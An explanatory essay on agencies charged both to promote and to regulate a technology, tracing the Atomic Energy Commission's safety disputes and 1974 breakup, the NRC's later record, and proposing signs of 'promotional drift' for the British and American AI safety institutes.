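# Promotion and safety in one agency: the Atomic Energy Commission and the AI safety institutes

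## How promotion can weaken a safety body

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), created under a 1946 law, was the federal agency in charge of American nuclear energy until January 1975. From 1954 its job was both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without regulating so heavily that it held back the industry, according to *Our History*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work. Critics in the 1960s charged that the rules were too weak. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies, and Congress abolished the AEC.

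In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and develop methods and guidance for such tests. Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. Both governments have since removed the word "safety" from their institute's name.

### The dual mandate

A dual mandate is a legal duty on one agency both to promote an industry or technology and to regulate its safety. The AEC is the best-known agency to have had one. Another was the US Minerals Management Service, which sold offshore oil leases, collected the revenue and regulated rig safety until the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 led the government to break it up. The commission that investigated the spill found that the service had a built-in incentive to promote drilling from the start, according to Safety+Health's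 *Blame to go around*. In nuclear power, the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) now obliges its member states to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, explains this harm through the economics of delegation, in which a principal (here, mainly Congress) gives work to an agent (the agency) and rewards or punishes it according to what the principal can observe. An agency's goals are sometimes substitutes, meaning that effort spent on one makes another harder to reach. When one of those goals is also much easier to measure than the other, Biber argues, the agency will do too much of the measurable work and too little of the rest, even if its officials want exactly what Congress wants.

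Promoting reactors and reviewing their safety fit this description closely. Anyone can count the licences an agency has granted and the months an application has waited. An accident that did not happen leaves no record, and no reviewer can show which extra requirement prevented it. Extra review also delays licences.

Suppose the agency's engineers cannot tell whether a proposed plant's emergency cooling would work in some rare failure. If the agency asks for another year of tests, the company bears the cost at once, and everybody knows who imposed it. If the agency grants the licence, probably nothing happens for years. For illustration, suppose the flaw gives each plant a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious accident per year. An official who approves one such plant and stays in the job for five years has about a 1 in 400 chance of still being there when it fails. An official who orders the delay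 is nearly certain to hear complaints about it. Each approval looks reasonable on its own, but if the agency decides every doubtful case this way and a hundred plants with the flaw run for twenty years each, the expected number of serious accidents is one.

Political oversight can make this worse. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, point out that politicians usually watch agencies by waiting for the media, interest groups and unhappy constituents to raise an alarm, which takes little effort. They argue that an agency's decisions become biased and inconsistent when these alarms are crude compared with the problem the agency has to judge. A company with a stalled application can raise the alarm the same week, but people whom an accident would hurt in fifteen years cannot, because they do not know that they will be the victims.

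Every licensing agency hears complaints about delay, but when the agency also has a duty to promote, delay becomes a failure at its own job. An official who wants one more test has to argue against colleagues whose aim is just as lawful. Some statistical evidence supports this. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) studied a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. Where an agency had to support and restrain the same target, its staff were less sure of its priorities, and that uncertainty helped to explain the poor results.

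The bias can also favour delay. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must keep unsafe drugs off the market and review new ones promptly, and critics often say it is too cautious. An article on Econlib, an economics website, explains that an unsafe drug harms identifiable patients and makes headlines, while the harm from a late approval is diffuse and not clearly anyone's fault. With reactors, delay is the visible error and the harm from a wrong approval is harder to see. The mechanism therefore predicts a tilt towards approval only under certain conditions, chiefly when harm is rare and slow to appear and the applicant is organised and impatient. An accident can quickly reverse that tilt.

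A more general objection is that splitting promotion from regulation has drawbacks of its own. Carrigan, in *Structured to Fail?*, finds that regulators with other important functions generally do worse than other agencies, but also that keeping even conflicting goals in one agency can be better than dividing them. Work on one task may help with the other. When Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve after the 2008 financial crisis, former Fed chairs replied that close contact with banks gave it knowledge it needed as a central bank. Carrigan also argues that regulation need not lose out, since public and political pressure can push an agency towards either mission. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, look for lessons for AI in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that both promotes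 and controls nuclear technology. A dual mandate is therefore a good reason to inspect an agency's decisions, but does not by itself show that safety has suffered.

### Capture, and bodies that cannot say no

Regulatory capture differs from a dual mandate, though people often describe a safety agency that is soft on industry as "captured". A regulator is captured when its decisions shift towards the interests of the industry it oversees. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss add that the shift must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself", in a definition quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* Industry can capture an agency whose only job is safety, while an agency with a dual mandate can neglect safety even if no company does anything to cause it.

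The distinction between capture and a mandate to promote matters most for assigning blame. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring capture against what the legislature intended when it passed the statute. By that standard, an agency that promotes an industry because Congress ordered it to is carrying out the law, even if the law is bad. The remedy is then to rewrite the mandate, since removing industry-friendly officials would not solve the problem.

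Capture is also easy to allege. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would adopt the railroads' view. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected capture, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that capture happened. The same caution applies to speeches about AI by ministers and technology executives.

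The AEC and the AI institutes also differ in their power over companies. The AEC was a regulator, a body that can legally permit, forbid or penalise conduct. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* defines a nuclear regulator by its authority to grant licences, and requires states to prohibit running a plant without a licence. The AI institutes began as evaluation bodies, which test and report on a technology but cannot permit or forbid its use.

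Biber draws a similar contrast between agencies that oversee other agencies. Some can block a decision, while others can only comment on it and must rely on persuasion or embarrassment to have any effect. An AI institute has much the same relationship to AI companies as the second kind of agency has to those it oversees. It cannot order a company to delay a product, so it attracts less blame for delay. The pressure to be helpful instead affects which dangers it looks for, how it words its findings, and whether it publishes them. If companies hand over their models voluntarily, the institute also needs to stay on good terms with them.

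### Five signs of promotional drift

Promotional drift occurs when a safety body's mandate, work or independence gives way to promoting the technology it assesses. The term describes this change without specifying its cause, and has no established theory behind it. A new law, industry lobbying or a change of government could each produce it.

A new name is weak evidence that a body has drifted away from safety. In an opinion piece on the first American renaming, Carvao (2025) argued that the change marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. That may be right, but an office's name and its work can change independently. An observer can check five other things. Several of these tests come from an IAEA safety guide on organising a nuclear regulator, and they need some adapting for a body that grants no licences.

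The written mandate, meaning the statute, order or founding document that sets out what the body is for, comes first because everything else depends on it. A new duty to speed up adoption or to help domestic companies compete would count as drift, and so would the deletion of a duty to study severe risks. If the body gets a new title but keeps its safety duties intact, that would be evidence against drift. A mandate can also become narrower without becoming promotional, as when a body gives up work on biased algorithms to concentrate on AI-assisted weapons.

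A regulator's legal powers are simple to check, because it either can or cannot refuse a licence, inspect a site or revoke permission. Losing any of these powers while the hazard remains would be strong evidence of drift. If an evaluation body never had such powers, their absence is a weakness of design rather than a sign of drift. But it can lose a supporting rule, such as a legal requirement that companies report their test results to the government. A new power to demand information or access to models would be evidence against drift.

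A safety body's funding and staffing show what the government wants it to do, even if its mandate differs. The IAEA calls adequate and stable funding fundamental to independence, and advises that the parts of government responsible for promoting nuclear technology should have no say over the regulator's budget. It also links independence to competence, since a body without its own experts has to rely on the judgment of others. Drift toward promotion would look like cuts to the testing teams while money for promotional work grows, or the loss of specialists who aren't replaced. Stable or rising spending on safety tests would be evidence against it. The total budget can mislead, because it may grow while the share spent on safety shrinks.

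The most telling sign of drift in an evaluation body is probably a change in what it tests and publishes, since its influence rests mostly on its findings. It has drifted if it stops testing for a serious hazard that remains, spends its time showing that domestic products beat foreign ones, or habitually withholds results that companies would dislike. Continued publication of unwelcome findings about powerful domestic firms is about the best evidence against drift that an outsider can get. Silence is harder to interpret because a body may withhold details that would help an attacker, and the IAEA itself allows for the protection of sensitive information. The useful comparison is therefore with what the same body published before.

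Independence in appointments and reporting concerns who can put pressure on the people doing the work. The OECD's guidance *Creating a Culture of Independence* lists governments, politicians and outside interest groups as well as industry. At the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Carrigan records that critics blamed this arrangement for the regulator's weak oversight. Signs that a safety body was losing its independence would include the dismissal of a director over an inconvenient result, or a new rule that a department responsible for the industry's growth must clear reports before publication. Protected terms of office and outside review would be evidence against such a loss.

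Ordinary political control is not drift by itself. No public body is wholly independent, and the IAEA recommends a direct reporting line to the top of government as one way to keep a regulator accountable. A regulator with formal guarantees of independence may also still lack it in practice. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), which drew on a survey of 48 regulators, concluded that such guarantees work only if they shape what leaders and staff do every day.

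The five signs may give different answers about whether the AI institutes are now repeating the AEC's conflict, and all of them measure change from a starting point. The starting points were very different. The AEC's conflict was in its statute from 1954, and the commission had the power to license the industry it was promoting. The AI institutes started in 2023 as testers without a veto, inside government departments that also want the AI industry to grow.

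## How the Atomic Energy Commission was broken up, 1963 to 1975

The AEC's conflict of interest was already well known in 1963. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, had considered a bill to divide it as early as 1956. That year the AEC let a group of utilities start building an experimental reactor in Michigan despite the doubts of its own safety advisers. But there were few reactors to license, and splitting the agency seemed premature until utilities began to order dozens of them.

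### The reactor boom

In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but wanted to convince utilities that nuclear power could compete with coal. Westinghouse responded with similar offers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports four reactor sales in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity that American utilities ordered.

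The plants also became much larger. Oyster Creek had a planned output of 515 megawatts. By the time it started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 bigger units, most of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Operating experience came mainly from plants of 200 megawatts or less, and engineers called the practice of designing much larger ones "design by extrapolation".

Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, so the average employee's workload more than quadrupled. Getting a construction permit took about a year in 1965 and over 18 months in 1970. One utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". The staff were under pressure to work faster while reactor designs were becoming harder to judge.

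### The accident study that the AEC withheld

In 1957 the AEC had published WASH-740, in which Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident could at worst kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year, promising $500 million of government cover for accident claims beyond what private insurers would pay. The promise would not extend to reactors licensed after August 1967. When the Joint Committee took up the law in 1964, Representative Chet Holifield, one of the committee's leading members, asked almost in passing whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study, and a commissioner said it would.

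*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) uses the agency's own files to describe what came next. The AEC wanted Congress to extend Price-Anderson, so it needed an estimate of worst-case accident damage high enough to justify government insurance. But a high estimate would also help the coal lobby and the local groups fighting new plants. The Brookhaven scientists assumed a 1,000-megawatt reactor whose core melted, whose safety systems all failed and whose containment building had a large hole in it. They projected damage of $17 billion and significant contamination of 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres. After one early estimate of 45,000 deaths, Brookhaven decided to leave out casualty figures.

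AEC officials hoped that a low probability would offset these numbers. Brookhaven declined to estimate one, so the agency turned to a consultancy, the Planning Research Corporation. From 1,500 reactor-years of operation, the firm could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year. Even if the true risk were 1 in 500, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years. The firm's experts believed the real risk was lower, but they had too little data to prove it. Clifford Beck, the AEC regulator in charge of the update, also cited expert guesses as low as one in a billion.

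Beck showed the drafts to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, which wanted the findings reduced to a few bland phrases. One commissioner, John Palfrey, argued for publication. The AEC was considering reactors inside cities while asking the government to insure them, and Palfrey warned his colleagues that this amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too big for the companies to bear.

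Palfrey eventually gave way. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter after clearing a draft with Holifield. Seaborg wrote that a major accident was now less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate. He gave no figures. When David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a plant in California, asked for the new study, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

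Walker concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development compromised its regulatory work, though he does not think the agency hid a scientific discovery. The update mostly confirmed that a bigger reactor could do more harm if everything failed, and the AEC had good reason to expect its opponents to quote the worst case without the odds. But the files support Walker's conclusion, because they record officials discussing the effect on the industry while deciding what the public should know. The officials also let the industry comment on the drafts and misled a member of the public about whether the drafts existed.

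### Radiation limits and Calvert Cliffs

In the autumn of 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the AEC-funded Lawrence Livermore laboratory, attacked the agency over its radiation limits. They calculated that if everyone in the United States received the dose that the rules permitted for the general population, there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. They first asked the AEC to cut its limits tenfold, and then to allow no release of radioactivity at all.

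The AEC replied that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from the effects of much higher doses, and that the whole country could not possibly receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary. The AEC's rules assumed that a person stood outdoors at the edge of the site every hour of the year, and in 1968 most plants released less than 3 per cent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 per cent in gases. Most radiation specialists sided with the agency.

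But if plants could stay so far below the limits, it was hard to explain why the limits had to be so high. In May 1969 Minnesota had already ordered one plant to keep its releases to about 3 per cent of what the AEC allowed. In June 1971 the AEC proposed new design targets that would cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100. The industry protested, and many critics doubted that the agency would enforce the targets. The dispute mainly showed that people who distrusted the AEC's motives now gave little weight to its scientific authority. It is poor evidence that normally operating plants were dangerous.

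Environmentalists also complained that power plants discharged warm water into rivers and lakes, where it could harm fish. The AEC answered that its legal authority covered only radiation, and the federal courts agreed. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, weakened that defence by requiring every federal agency to consider the environmental impact of its activities.

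The AEC read the new law narrowly. Under the rules it proposed in December 1970, licensing boards would consider environmental questions other than radiation only if a party to the case raised them. The agency would rely on other authorities' assessments of these questions instead of making its own, and it postponed considering them until March 1971. Its staff already had more applications than they could handle, and the AEC feared a "quantum leap" in the time each one took.

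Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, took the AEC to court. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" of the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act". The judges required the AEC to weigh environmental costs against benefits itself at every important stage of licensing, whether or not anybody had objected. It had to do this even if another agency had certified that a plant met water-quality standards, and even for plants already under construction. The case did not concern reactor accidents, but the AEC had lost it by trying to protect its licensing schedule. The ruling now threatened long delays for plants that were almost ready to run.

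### The emergency cooling hearings

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Water normally carries this heat away. If a large pipe breaks, the water rushes out and the fuel starts to overheat. The emergency core cooling system is a set of duplicate equipment that quickly feeds fresh water into the core to keep the fuel from melting.

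Reactors in the 1950s and early 1960s were small, and experts were confident that the containment building around the reactor would hold even if the core melted. Larger reactors gave off more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the panel of outside experts that reviewed licence applications, pressed the AEC to investigate. In October 1967 a task force reported that a meltdown was unlikely, but that molten fuel could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. The building no longer counted as an independent last barrier, so protection of the public depended heavily on a cooling system that nobody had tested under realistic accident conditions.

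In the AEC's planned Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), researchers at the agency's Idaho site would deliberately break a pipe in a small working reactor to see whether the emergency water reached the core. In 1967 they scheduled the tests with nuclear fuel for 1971 and 1972, but by early 1970 the AEC did not expect the main ones to begin before late 1974.

The regulatory staff needed these results, but safety research belonged to the Division of Reactor Development and Technology. Its director, Milton Shaw, had a more urgent assignment, which was to develop the breeder reactor that the commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. When budgets tightened, Shaw shifted safety money to the breeder. According to Walker, annual spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million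 between 1968 and 1971. Some experiments stopped and researchers lost their jobs. Shaw also ignored the regulators' requests for a study of reactors that could survive a meltdown.

The breeder was only partly to blame for the delay. Its own safety research cost only $7 million in the 1970 fiscal year. Walker also points to a badly managed contractor, a redesign of LOFT, strict quality rules and general pressure on federal spending. Reactor manufacturers thought much of the research unnecessary and resisted paying for it, so Shaw was not doing what they wanted. The AEC was pursuing its own ambition for a future technology, which its statute allowed and Congress encouraged, and this is better explained by its dual mandate than by industry capture.

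In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small preliminary experiments, known as the semiscale tests. They heated an artificial core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without touching the core.

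The rig was a crude model of a power reactor. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four. With only one loop, the water was more likely to escape before it reached the core, so the system might still work in a real plant. But the tests did show that the AEC's methods of calculation had failed to predict what happened in a simple model. A scientist who worked on the experiments said he was fairly sure that emergency water could flood a real core, but that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

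Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had meanwhile tested the cladding, the metal tube that encloses the fuel. Industry experiments had suggested that overheated tubes would swell by no more than 60 per cent. The Oak Ridge team found that they might swell by more than 100 per cent, which could block the passages for cooling water. Manufacturers also claimed that cladding would hold up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,480 Celsius). At Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or after 35 minutes at 1,950. Brittle tubes can shatter and cause the core to collapse, which makes it much harder to cool.

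Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, told the ACRS in March 1971 that the tests had made his staff doubt whether they could testify "with reasonable assurance" that the cooling systems were adequate. Several plants were waiting for permits. Price gave the problem to a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a former chairman of the ACRS. Hanauer soon learned from Shaw's division that eight of the 12 people working on the LOFT support tests in Idaho were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. The semiscale rig had also been taken apart to build a better one, and there was no money to put it back together.

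The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, until two of the committee's members heard about them on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* reported them on its front page on 26 May 1971. The following month, before Hanauer's group had finished its study, the agency decided to publish interim criteria for emergency cooling at every plant. These capped the calculated temperature of the cladding at 2,300 degrees, and some plants would have to run at reduced power to comply. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest against the misuse of technology, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the doubts, though they used milder language.

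The AEC then called a single hearing on emergency cooling for all reactors, hoping to keep the subject out of individual licensing cases. The hearing opened on 27 January 1972, took up 135 days over the next year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. The testimony made front-page news, partly because it revealed that the agency's own experts disagreed about the value of the interim criteria.

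Walker and Wellock describe the changes in the final rule as small but important. The rule lowered the temperature limit from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius) and added a requirement that no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness oxidise. Hot steam oxidises the metal and makes it brittle, and the damage depends on time as well as temperature. A temperature limit alone would not have covered the slow embrittlement that Oak Ridge had measured at 1,950 degrees.

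The regulatory staff never thought that existing designs were fundamentally flawed, and the hearings did not prove them wrong. The AEC's handling of the question did it more harm. Walker and Wellock argue that the agency should have admitted the problem and taken time to study it, but instead rushed to settle the matter before the uncertainty could damage confidence or delay licences. For years the federal budget office had asked why the AEC needed safety research if reactors were safe enough to license. After 1971 informed observers questioned the licensing instead, because the AEC still needed the research.

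### The agency as referee

Seaborg resigned in July 1971 after ten years as chairman. His successor, James Schlesinger, came from the budget office and had no long-standing attachment to nuclear power. He and his colleagues decided not to appeal the Calvert Cliffs ruling, which dismayed utilities with nearly finished plants.

On 20 October 1971 Schlesinger explained the decision to an industry audience at Bal Harbour, Florida. He said the AEC had been justified in promoting and protecting nuclear power while the industry was getting started, but that the industry was now close to maturity. In a message unlike any the industry had heard from a chairman before, he told them not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". The agency's job, he said, was "primarily to perform as a referee serving the public interest".

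Some real changes followed. L. Manning Muntzing replaced Price as director of regulation. In 1972 the AEC commissioned Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability of a severe accident, which the WASH-740 update had failed to do. In 1973 the next chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research for water-cooled reactors away from Shaw's division. The regulatory budget rose from $16 million in fiscal 1971 to $54 million in fiscal 1974, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). Over those three years, regulation's share of the AEC's combined spending on regulation and civilian reactor development doubled from about 7 to 14 per cent.

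The reforms did not restore the agency's reputation. In 1970 the AEC had announced plans to bury radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, before investigating the geology properly. The state geologist objected, and by 1972 the AEC had to concede that the objections were sound. More and more licence applications ended in contested hearings. The reforms also left the same commissioners responsible for both reactor development and reactor safety, and even the new safety research office reported to the development side of the agency. A later chairman could easily reverse Schlesinger's instruction that the AEC behave like a referee.

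### How an energy bill divided the agency

The plan that finally divided the AEC grew out of a reorganisation of energy policy. In March 1971 President Nixon proposed a Department of Natural Resources that would set policy and funding for the AEC's research but otherwise leave the agency unchanged, with promotion and regulation still together. Congress did not pass this proposal. In June 1973 Nixon proposed making the AEC's laboratories and research staff the core of an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), responsible for coal, solar and other energy as well as nuclear power. The regulators would go to a separate commission.

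The Arab oil embargo began that October. In a televised address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to act on the research agency before his other proposals, because the country needed to become self-sufficient in energy. Administration witnesses told the Senate committee that ERDA should not have to wait, since it would carry out a five-year, $10 billion research programme.

People who wanted more nuclear power had their own reasons to support the split. A commission that only regulated might issue licences faster, and Walker and Wellock treat that hope as part of Nixon's purpose. The AEC's poor reputation also hurt the industry, since every concealed test result gave opponents another argument in licensing hearings. The Joint Committee had spent years urging the AEC to build reactors and complaining about licensing delays. Yet Holifield, long one of the committee's most forceful advocates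 of nuclear power, sponsored the House bill and presented the final compromise between the two chambers.

Critics had long compared giving the AEC both roles to letting "the fox guard the henhouse". They welcomed separation but were wary of the bill. Environmental groups warned the Senate committee that ERDA might favour nuclear power over all other energy sources. By the committee's figures, 5,988 of ERDA's roughly 7,100 planned employees would come from the AEC. The senators responded with a clause against giving any energy technology "unwarranted priority", and wanted guaranteed funding for alternatives to nuclear power.

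The Senate committee also rewrote the regulatory half of the bill. The administration's version would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission, kept its existing commissioners without a new Senate vote, and left the regulators dependent on ERDA or outside contractors for safety research. The committee described the existing regulatory division as "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side, and gave the new commission its own research office. It also proposed civil and criminal penalties for officers and employees of nuclear companies and their suppliers who failed to report dangerous defects.

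Energy policy probably determined when the AEC was broken up. The safety disputes peaked in 1971 and 1972 and led to hearings, a court ruling against the AEC and a new chairman, but no law dividing the agency. Congress passed that law after the 1973 oil embargo, in a bill whose main purpose was energy research. In the White House file *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the budget office lists consolidating that research as the first of the bill's three purposes, ahead of separating regulation from promotion, which it calls "a reform long sought by many groups".

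Safety concerns better explain why the regulators became independent. To create ERDA, Congress had to move the AEC's laboratories, but it could have moved the regulators along with them. A decade of safety disputes had made that hard to defend, and the senators' amendments addressed particular failures of the AEC, especially that people developing reactors controlled safety research. The oil crisis may have brought the split forward by years, but without the safety disputes the AEC might have become a general energy department that still licensed the reactors it promoted.

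President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The U.S. Congress (*Public Law 93-438*, 1974) declared in the Act that it was "in the public interest" to separate licensing and regulation from the AEC's other work. The Act abolished the AEC. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) received the laboratories, the reactor development programmes and the nuclear weapons work, together with energy research from several other agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received the power to license and regulate civilian nuclear facilities. It had five commissioners and three main offices, for reactors, nuclear materials and research. The Act also created an Energy Resources Council to coordinate policy between departments.

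ERDA and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the break-up by the official historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy. The budget office had expected ERDA to have about 7,100 employees and $4.2 billion in its first fiscal year, and the NRC about 1,900 employees and $140 million.

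## What separating regulation from promotion achieved

The NRC started in January 1975 with the AEC's regulators, rules and unresolved safety questions. Walker and Wellock write that it continued the licensing and rule-making that the same staff had done for two decades. But nobody responsible for developing reactors could now overrule them. If the AEC's weakness as a regulator had come mainly from its dual mandate, its former staff should have become noticeably tougher after the separation.

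The NRC's first test came in March 1975, within weeks of the separation, when a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. It showed that a single event could knock out several systems that engineers expected to back each other up. Four years later, the NRC still required licence applicants to analyse only accidents in which one system or component failed.

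### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out. The control room instruments were confusing, and the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but they cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of iodine-131 escaped. Studies of the local population over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

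In 1979 the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, appointed by President Carter and chaired by John Kemeny, found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put overall safety first. A serving NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The commission also found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of NRC reform from a non-profit that favours more nuclear power, quotes this last passage.

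The commission also explained how the NRC had overlooked particular dangers. The NRC's design reviews concentrated on equipment classed as "safety-related". The relief valve that stuck open was not in that class because a second valve behind it could block a leak, and the second valve was left out because the relief valve was in front of it.

In 1976 the ACRS recommended further study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the Three Mile Island reactor began commercial operation. NRC staff labelled this a "generic" issue, meaning one that affected several plants, and the agency could license a plant without resolving its generic issues. It licensed the reactor two years later. Also in 1978, an NRC inspector raised concerns that operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had turned off emergency cooling water during an incident the year before. After about five months without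 progress, he took his concerns directly to two commissioners, meeting them one week before operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake.

Old loyalties only partly explain this. The NRC did its full safety review at the operating licence stage, when a utility had already spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and the commission thought this could make reviewers reluctant to order major changes. The NRC had also been considering a requirement for better instruments to diagnose accidents since 1975, but industry opposition had delayed it. The 1974 split removed one source of pressure to approve plants, but even an agency with an entirely new staff and no history of promotion would have faced both of these problems.

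### Stricter oversight and the 1998 budget threat

The accident changed the NRC's behaviour more than the split had. The agency stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, demanded better operator training and set up an office to study operating data from the whole industry. It issued no new operating licences until February 1980. According to Longstreth and colleagues, it imposed eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

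American nuclear plants became much more reliable, running just over 60 per cent of the time in the 1980s and more than 90 per cent by 2000. Reliability is only a rough guide to safety, and the NRC was not solely responsible for the improvement, since the companies had set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident. But stricter regulation evidently did not stop plants from running well.

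The companies nevertheless resented it. A 1994 study by the consultants Towers Perrin for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main trade group, called the NRC's approach "negative and punitive" and said it diverted money and attention from the most important safety issues. Forty-one per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. The industry had paid for this study, but the NRC's own inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to concentrate on what mattered most for safety. In 1997 Congress's auditors criticised the NRC for the opposite fault, letting declining plants leave safety deficiencies uncorrected.

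At a Senate hearing in July 1998, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it adopted rules that set a safety result, left companies some choice in how to achieve it, and directed most scrutiny to the largest risks. The NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, replied that the agency was already working on this. The agency suspended its system for rating plants and in 2000 introduced a replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, which graded problems by their importance for safety. Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the new system, so it is hard to call it just a concession to the industry. Still, 23 years after the split, a legislator had used the agency's budget to push it in a direction that the regulated companies wanted.

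The 2002 case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant is stronger evidence that a regulator with no promotional duty can put a company's finances first. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down by the end of 2001 so that inspectors could look for cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel, but it let the owner wait until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple into the vessel's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to wait largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

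### Did the NRC make nuclear power too expensive?

Many supporters of nuclear power draw the opposite lesson from the NRC's history. An agency that answers only for safety takes the blame for an accident and gets no credit for cheap electricity, so it has little reason to stop adding requirements. Longstreth and colleagues cite evidence that nuclear power is far safer than coal. If excessive caution keeps coal plants running, people die from air pollution and nobody holds the nuclear regulator responsible. This is a serious argument against judging the NRC by reactor accidents alone, and the FDA has the same problem with slow drug approvals.

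The cost of building nuclear plants rose sharply. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts, licensed in 1960, cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts. Seabrook in New Hampshire, licensed in 1990, cost over $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts. Seabrook therefore cost about 23 times as much per megawatt, or roughly five times as much after adjusting for general inflation. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years from construction permit to operating licence and the second took 13.

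Much of the increase in reactor construction costs began before the NRC existed. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office compared projected and actual costs, excluding interest and general inflation, for 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. Those begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice what their owners had projected, and those begun in the next two years cost almost three times the projection. Most of the 1966 and 1967 reactors were running before the NRC opened in 1975, so separating regulation from promotion cannot have caused their overruns.

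Cost overruns on earlier reactors do not rule out regulation as a cause, because the AEC was tightening its own requirements at the time. Reactors begun in 1974 and 1975, which utilities finished under the NRC, had even larger overruns, costing nearly four times the projections.

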